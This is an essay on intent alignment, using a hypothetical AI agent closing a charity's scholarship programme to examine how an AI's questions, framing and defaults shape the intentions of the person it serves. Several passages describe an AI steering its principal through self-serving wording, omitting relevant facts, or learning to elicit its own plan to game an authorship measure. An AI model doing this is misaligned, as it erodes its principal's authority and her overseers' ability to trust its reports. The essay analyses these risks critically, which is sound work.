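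John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) argues, roughly, that a person's desire is autonomous if she didn't resist the way it developed when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. She must be able to think about that development reasonably clearly and without deceiving herself, and the influence that shaped the desire mustn't be what stops her from objecting.

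Christman's test separates cases that Frankfurt's can't. If the agent told the director, "You might have chosen tutoring if I had mentioned it first," she could well reply that it was a close call and she is content with her answer. She would be less forgiving if she learned that the agent had chosen the wording to suit itself. But the test relies on her hypothetical response, so it has the same problem as "if asked". Whether she would resist the influence may depend on how someone describes it to her. The agent can reduce this problem by telling her how it chose its question and giving her an actual chance to object.

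### Two honest assistants with different menus

Suppose one assistant offers the director a choice between paying the fees in full and paying them for a year, and she chooses a year. Another, equally honest, offers her a choice between ending the funding in August and helping the students find other funders, and she chooses to help them find other funders. Ram and colleagues describe many systems in which a person forms an intent by selecting among candidates the system offers. They note that different candidates would have produced a different intent, and they call the resulting intent co-authored.

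An intention doesn't lose the principal's authority just because an AI helped form it. A client who accepts an architect's design has decided what to build, even if she would have liked a different design from another architect equally well. Either assistant could rely on the director's answer if it had offered the options it could think of and left her free to suggest something else.

It would be different if the assistant had thought of an option and withheld it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a pregnant woman with diabetes whose doctor hadn't warned her of a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor said that if she told such women, they would ask for caesareans, which she didn't think were in their interests. The baby suffered severe injuries. The court held that doctors must take reasonable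 care to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

Disclosure of alternatives is therefore a plausible condition on authority, and the "reasonable person" part of the test helps an AI because it doesn't require the principal to have a settled view. Disclosure keeps the agent from hiding options, but no list is complete, so the agent still has to judge which options are reasonable for a charity like this one. A list of twelve arrangements would also leave the director relying on the agent's summary of them.

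### A question that saves the assistant work

An agent trying to reduce its own work could ask, "Shall I end all the payments together, to keep the closure simple?" So could an agent whose principal, the director, complained last week that the closure was taking up all her time. She might say yes to both for the same reasons.

Accounts of manipulation differ on whether these are different cases. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This test depends on how the words affect the director, so the result is the same for both agents. Robert Noggle's account, which he first set out in 1996, depends on the influencer's aim. He holds that an influencer manipulates someone by trying to make her beliefs, desires or feelings depart from what the influencer thinks they should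 be. By this standard, an agent manipulates the director if it believes the students matter more than a tidy closure but draws her attention to tidiness, even with a mild question.

Noggle's account fits people better than it fits trained systems, which can pick up a convenient wording in training without any such belief or plan. Either way, the director would have answered a question whose wording served somebody else's purpose. To judge whether her answer carries her authority, it makes more sense to ask what selected the wording than what the assistant intended.

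Defenders of nudging, such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein in *Nudge* (2008), point out that somebody has to arrange the options and that no arrangement is neutral. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a question with no influence, but it doesn't excuse a cafeteria that puts its most profitable food there and tells customers it is only giving them what they want.

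Requiring the asker to have no stake in the answer would rule out too much, because surgeons earn money from surgery and patients can still authorize them to operate. The law requires less. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had used cells from a patient's spleen to develop a valuable cell line. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose research or financial interests that could affect his medical judgement. An AI can disclose that one option is less work for it, but it may not be able to disclose a habit of wording that it acquired in training and that nobody has detected. Somebody else, such as the developer, would have to test for that habit. Even an asker with no stake can influence the answer, as the experiments on framing show.

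### The fortieth question

By Thursday afternoon the agent has asked the director thirty-nine questions, most of them about invoices. Its fortieth question is whether to end the students' payments in August, and she presses "Approve" without reading it.

Another director might have told the agent on Monday to settle anything under £500 without consulting her. She won't read those questions either, but she knows which decisions she has handed over and roughly what they could cost. The director who approved the fortieth question doesn't know that she has decided anything about the students, so she has followed the procedure for giving permission without giving it in the sense that matters. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, makes a similar distinction between a patient who authorizes a treatment with understanding and one whose consent merely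 satisfies the institution's rules.

Courts often hold people to contracts they signed without reading, mainly because the other party relied on the signature and couldn't know that the document hadn't been read. The students could make this argument if they had received a letter promising to pay their fees, but the agent usually can't, because it can see that she approved a page of text in two seconds. In *Montgomery*, the court said that a doctor doesn't discharge the duty to inform by routinely demanding a signature or by overwhelming the patient with technical detail.

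Time to reconsider might help. European consumers, for example, have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. A pause would give the director a chance to notice what she had approved and let the brief shifts that accompany a decision fade. But it would not help someone who never looks again, and students who need to know whether to register in September may not be able to wait.

In this case the agent would do better to ask less. It could handle the invoices under a standing instruction and ask her about the students separately, in a form that takes more than one tap to answer. It would then be choosing which of her decisions to bring to her, and it could be wrong about that too. She can check this choice more easily than forty separate questions, provided the agent tells her what it has stopped asking about.

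### An idea she takes for her own

In April the agent suggests paying the students for one more year. The director likes the plan, and by June she tells the board that she came up with it. Ram and colleagues call this an *induced* intent and warn that repeated collaboration with AI systems can produce many such intents.

Another director might adopt the same plan and remember where it came from. On Frankfurt's account the two are equally autonomous, and it does seem harsh to say that a decision loses its authority because somebody forgot a conversation, as people often do. But the director who remembers can allow for the source. She might reflect that the agent tends to suggest compromises, or ask what it had left out. The director who believes the idea was hers has no reason to check it in that way, and the board may give the plan more weight as the judgement of someone who knows the charity.

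Ram and colleagues propose that systems keep a record of who contributed what. One program they reviewed, CoExploreDS, already marks which parts of a design came from the user and which from the AI. With such a record, the director could apply Christman's test to herself in June by looking at how the plan developed and considering whether she minds how it came about.

Records of this kind capture an agent's proposals better than its influence. If the agent mentioned tutoring first, or never mentioned the charity's promise, the log would show a plain question followed by the director's own words. Developers who rewarded an assistant for a low share of authorship could make this worse, because the assistant might learn to keep asking questions until the user proposed the assistant's plan. A useful record would have to include the exact question, the options the agent considered but didn't show,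 and anything it knew that favoured the other side.

Ram and colleagues also suggest that the record could be used to hold whoever introduced an intent responsible for it and for the consequences of acting on it. That seems wrong when the principal has considered a proposal and adopted it. A government minister answers for a policy that civil servants drafted, and the students could fairly hold the director to account for a plan that the agent thought of. The record is more useful for finding out whether she considered the plan.

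### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Disclosure, declared interests, time and records all apply to a single question. An agent that works with the director for years could satisfy them every time and still change what she cares about. Kanwal and Tran address this longer process. In *Constructive Alignment*, they argue that an AI which merely satisfies expressed preferences could be respecting people's agency or could be shaping them to want what it provides, and that the standard definition of alignment can't tell these apart. They propose five limits on how an AI may affect a person while it pursues her well-being:

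- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't cause too much conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, she shouldn't reject what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: it shouldn't move her preferences too far or too fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't add to the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

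Bounded influence is the one that bears most directly on the wording of questions. Let θ_t be the person's preferences at time t, π the AI's way of behaving and π₀ some baseline way of behaving. The AI's influence at time t is the distance d between the preferences expected under each:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

The AI must keep every Δ(t) below a limit on speed, δ_max, and their sum over the whole period below a budget, B.

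Suppose the director's preferences consist of w, the weight she gives the students against tutoring. On the scores used earlier, she should pay their fees if w is above 0.43. Without the agent's question, she would discuss the matter with her treasurer and be expected to reach 0.50. After a question from the agent that starts with tutoring, she would be expected to reach 0.38. The influence is 0.12 a day, or 0.60 over five days, and it reverses her decision. Another director might go from 0.90 to 0.60, which is two and a half times the influence, and still pay. The measure therefore tracks how much an AI changes a person, which matters for its own sake, but not how much of a particular decision the AI made. It also compares averages, so it could show no influence from a question that was equally likely to push her either way.

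The other limits have similar gaps. Both of the agent's fair wordings satisfy epistemic integrity because neither adds a factual error. Inner coherence might even discourage the agent from mentioning the promise, since mentioning it would make the director feel the conflict between her commitments. Kanwal and Tran allow for some conflict and want systems to support deliberation, so a sensible tolerance for conflict could avoid this.

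They leave that choice open, along with the distance, the limits and the baseline. For a tutoring program, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor, and one could likewise compare a charity's agent with a competent deputy. They acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because keeping the AI's influence small would then preserve the harm. They present the five limits as one possible set and think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. This seems reasonable, since an assistant that asks once about a bank form needs much less oversight than one that helps to run a charity for ten years.

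### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should treat users' intentions, around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent. Another is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that when instructions don't address a situation, models should use good judgement while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

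The passage most relevant to the director appears in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). It says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and it can raise these points with them. But the Spec favours the user's real answer over a hypothetical one, so the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

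The passage gives less guidance on a real answer that the model's question helped to produce. In an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to avoid steering users with an agenda. That instruction covers the agent aiming for a simple closure, but not an agent with no agenda that has to mention something first. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so fail to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, and this would be a difficult case. The Spec is also a statement of aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its deployed models don't yet fully reflect it.

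Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, has more detailed rules about influence. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", avoid assuming too much about what they really want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It should never create false impressions, including by selective emphasis or deceptive framing, and it should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. The constitution defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency.

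By these rules, an agent that knew about the promise to the students and left it out to get a quick "yes" would probably be at fault for selective emphasis. The two fair wordings are again harder to judge, because neither creates a false belief or obviously bypasses the director's rational agency, since she reasons about her answer in both cases. The instruction to ask about ambiguity doesn't quite fit either. Someone who says "bank" usually already means either a lender or a riverside, but the director hadn't decided whether "close the programme" covered the current students.

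The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what a user explicitly requests. It considers a financial adviser who spontaneously moves a client's money into bad investments more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. An AI's questions can make it unclear which standard applies. If the agent ends the payments after the director says yes to its leading question, she has explicitly requested that action, though the idea, the wording and the reason all came from the agent. An adviser who had talked the client into giving the instruction would seem closer to the one who acted spontaneously. The higher standard should therefore apply to the question as well as to the act, since the agent chose its question on its own judgement.

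Anthropic also urges care because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. No single conversation would reveal this effect. If one model advises a thousand charities and always mentions the cost of current students first, each director may give an informed answer that her agent can properly act on, but many more students might lose their funding than if a thousand human deputies had each asked in their own way.

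## Whether intentions remain easier to ask about than values

An AI built to act on people's values would also have to learn what those values are. If it learned by asking, its questions, too, would have to mention something first. So the difficulties of asking a principal what she intends count against intent alignment only where it is easier to ask about values.

Many of the same difficulties arise in asking about intentions and values. The experiments on bets, framing and defaults mostly measured preferences, which are neither intentions nor basic values. Developers who want their models to reflect human values usually collect preferences too, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes them for substituting preferences for values when they train models on human feedback. If a rater's preference changes with the order of the replies, it is poor evidence of both what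 she values and what she intends. People may even have worse access to their values than to their intentions. The business students left out about half of the objectives that mattered to them in choosing a school, but they could presumably have named the school they intended to go to.

Herd contrasts an AI that follows instructions with a sovereign one, but the two differ in whom they serve, what they act on and who makes the final decision. One person is easier to consult than humanity, whether the agent asks about her intentions or her values. A board may disagree about what it intends, and in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* Herd lists conflicting instructions from a group among the questions he can't yet answer. A fair comparison would change only whether the agent asks about intentions or values, and would put both kinds of question to a single director who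 can always overrule it.

### Narrow questions about the near future

Herd first argued in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that following instructions avoids the need for a precise and stable specification of human values. Questions about intentions can also be much narrower than questions about values. "Should the last payment go out on 31 August?" has few possible answers, and the director can picture each of them. "How much does a charity owe the people it already helps, compared with people it could help instead?" is harder to answer, and the answer is harder to turn into a plan.

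Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give this defence some support, although they reject the idea that an AI should aim to satisfy preferences. They propose that a person first evaluates her options by several standards, such as honesty or comfort, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. In narrow matters such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so an assistant can learn a complete ranking of the options. Such a ranking is unlikely to hold in other matters, so an agent that has learned how the director chooses a printer cannot infer from that what she would do for a student.

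Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make an exception for sharp practical or moral dilemmas, but even a narrow question can raise one. The agent's question about the students, for example, concerns only twelve people and one sum of money. The answer to a narrow question can also depend on how it is asked. The players at the Four Queens faced a very narrow question, yet most of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other one.

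Asking about the near future has clearer benefits. The director can predict what she will want on Friday better than what she will want in spring, and she will soon find out if she was wrong. But passing wants also have more influence on near-term choices. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people choosing between two distant rewards plan to wait for the better, later one, then switch to the earlier one as it approaches. A question about what matters to the director in general is less exposed to this, because it doesn't offer her an immediate reward.

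### Correcting answers as the work proceeds

Herd also argues that an AI can start with an approximate understanding and improve it. In his 2025 post, he says one strength of instruction-following is that developers have less need to get alignment right on the first real try. He suggests that the AI could predict the likely results of a major request before carrying it out. The charity's agent might forecast that seven of the twelve students will drop out if their payments end in August, and the director could then change her instruction before any letter went out.

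One reader of the post objected that doing what a principal means, rather than what she says, would ultimately require a perfect understanding of her values. Herd agreed that doing it perfectly would, but replied that following instructions tolerates far more error, because the principal can explain as fully as she likes and the AI can ask whenever it needs to.

This is true of errors that the principal can see. If the agent orders the wrong textbooks, the director will notice when the boxes arrive and can send them back. But if it ends the students' payments without telling her, she may learn of the mistake only when a student writes to say she has left her course. And if the agent's questions have made the director care more about a tidy closure than she used to, she may not see a mistake at all.

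An agent could also accept corrections about values. It could ask the director how much loyalty to current students matters to her, act on her answer and let her revise it later. Herd worries about an AI that no longer lets anybody revise its understanding. His argument is a strong reason to leave the last word with a person, but a weaker reason to ask that person about intentions rather than values.

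### Forming an intention and forming a value

A better reason to ask about intentions is that people can form them on the spot. If the director has no intention about the students, she can form one by deciding to pay them. But if it is unclear how much she values loyalty, she can't settle the matter by announcing a figure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better, but this takes time. So the existence premise's frequent failure for intentions matters less than it would for values, because the principal can supply the missing intention.

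Creating an intention may also be harmless where creating a value would not be. The director's intention about the students covers twelve people and ends when the last of them graduates. A new value would affect many of her later decisions and her judgement of the agent. If the agent's wording tips a close decision towards tutoring, she can still come to think she treated the students badly. But if a year of the agent's questions has made her care less about promises, she will have less reason to object to that decision or the next one like it.

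This defence has two weaknesses. First, an intention that does the director no harm can still lead to a student losing her degree. Second, intentions can gradually change values. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to think better of an option after choosing it, especially when their preference was weak to begin with, and that repeated actions can become commitments. An agent that repeatedly steered close decisions towards the tidier option might change what the director cares about without ever asking her.

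### Knowing what to ask

In *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (October 2025), Joe Rogero argues that an AI still has to understand values even if it can ask what is wanted. The principal answers in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, so the AI must either ask again or use its own judgement. If the director says "Let them finish", she leaves open whether a student who fails a year can repeat it, and whether the charity will go on paying for books. The agent could ask about both, but her answers would raise further questions, and at some point it has to stop asking and act. To stop safely, it has to know which of the unanswered questions she would care about.

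Choosing the first question requires the same knowledge. Suppose that closing the programme involves hundreds of open details and the director has time for ten questions. For each detail, the agent could multiply the chance that its own guess is wrong by how much she would mind:

Which letterhead to use: 0.40 × 1 = 0.4

Whether to end the students' funding: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

The agent should ask about the students first, even though it is much surer of its guess about them. It might estimate the chances from her past instructions, but the 1 and the 1,000 are claims about what she values.

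A rough estimate is often enough, as Herd would expect. If the agent put her concern for the students at 100, the second figure would be 2, and it would still ask about them first. But if it put her concern at 10, the figure would be 0.2, and it would ask about the letterhead first. An agent this badly mistaken may never ask about the students, and then her answers won't correct its mistake.

The agent could get some of this knowledge from sources other than the director. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards of its particular job, or those of a good assistant if it is general-purpose, instead of aiming to satisfy its user's preferences. Any competent deputy at a charity knows to find out who depends on a programme before closing it. An agent that followed this standard would ask about the students even if it knew nothing about this director. However, the standard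 is itself a judgement about what matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people whom such standards affect to negotiate them, so much of the learning about values would happen in public, before the agent spoke to anyone.

OpenAI likewise says that models must understand values as well as intentions to exercise the good judgement its Model Spec asks of them. According to Newsroom America, a new subsection of the Spec explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.

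Rogero concludes that an AI that handled all this well would in effect be acting on its developers' *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what they would want after full reflection. That conclusion seems too strong for the charity's agent. The agent needs a model of the director's values to choose its questions and fill small gaps, but her answer overrides the model on anything it asks about. An AI that acted on the model alone would also have to get the large questions right.

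### When readings of what someone wants conflict

Another reply to Herd's post points out that some readings of what a person wants are incompatible. Its example is someone who keeps trying and failing to give up smoking. On one reading, she doesn't really want to smoke, and each cigarette is a lapse. On another, she does want to smoke, and her attempts to stop are the mistake, perhaps made for other people's sake. If she tells an AI to order cigarettes, it can't satisfy both readings.

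Kanwal and Tran point out that when someone's immediate wants conflict with her longer-term commitments, it is unclear which should have authority. A question may settle this by addressing only one of them. If a smoker is trying to quit, "Shall I order some cigarettes?" appeals to her craving, and "Are you still giving up?" appeals to her commitment.

Intent alignment gives a partial answer: follow her decision to stop, not her craving. An AI that served her values would have to choose between the readings without this rule. But the rule helps less if she decided on Monday to stop and on Friday to start again, since an AI may not be able to tell whether Friday's order is a change of mind or a lapse.

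In reply to Rogero, Herd suggested that an AI could follow long-term intentions only where somebody has formed them. This avoids attributing to people a unified intent they don't have. Where nobody has formed an intention, the AI would still need another guide, and the person's values are the obvious candidate.

### General answers and specific ones

One argument for asking about values instead is that basic values change slowly. If the director says that the charity's promises come before its new projects, the agent can use her answer for years, whereas "Stop the payments on 31 August" is no use in September. But an answer about values may not settle the case at hand, for example if she thinks a wide range of weights for the students is reasonable.

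The difference is largely one of generality. Kanwal and Tran also cite research showing that people often keep the same goal while changing how they pursue it, so general intentions can be steady. The director has intended to close the programme since spring, and that intention may be as firm as her regard for promises. But her view about the twelve students will be new whether the agent asks what she intends to do or what she thinks would be right. With either question, general answers tend to last but leave a lot open, and an answer specific enough to settle the matter may be new.

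The AI can use both kinds of question. Early on, it could ask the director what the charity should protect when ending a programme, then use her reply to propose something specific that she can accept or reject. If the AI suggests principles of its own, it should include competing ones.

### Four kinds of task

For a particular task, it matters more whether the principal has settled the point and whether the AI can undo what it does. The closure of the scholarship programme includes tasks with all four combinations of these conditions.

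| | The agent can undo it | The agent can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **She has settled it** | Which account gets the tutoring money: ask, or look it up | Which old applications to delete: ask, and check the minutes |
| **She hasn't settled it** | The tutoring timetable: show drafts and try one | Whether the students lose their funding: neither questions nor drafts can reveal an answer |

The agent only needs to ask the director once which account to use, because it can move the money back if she names the wrong one. A second question would take more of her time than it was worth.

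Asking also works for the old applications, but the agent should take more care because she may misremember which ones the board agreed to keep. It should let her state the decision in her own words before it summarizes the minutes, since she might accept a mistaken summary, as people did in the choice blindness experiments.

For the timetable, it is better for the agent to show the director a draft than to ask what kind she wants. She may have no answer to that question, but she can probably see what is wrong with a draft, much as the sweater shoppers could often state a preference after seeing examples. The draft will influence her, but that matters less when she can try it for two weeks and change it. Herd's defence of correction works best in this kind of case.

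The agent can't observe whether its principal has settled a point, but it can often tell whether it could reverse an action, so when it is unsure which kind of task it has, it should start with what it could undo. Even judging what can be undone takes some knowledge of what people care about. For example, the agent can withdraw a letter the next day, but the family will already have spent a night believing that their daughter had to leave university.

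Questions and drafts can only help the director decide on the students' funding. Even a perfect model of her values wouldn't determine the decision if both plans fit them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar choice, between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They think a good assistant would help the person make their own choice with as much information as possible, without pretending to know which option is better. The charity's agent could help the director in this way by finding out which students have other funders.

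They also expect a good assistant to respect the values of people other than its user, including the students in this case. The director can say what she intends to do for the students, but not how much each of them would lose by leaving, so the agent would have to ask them.
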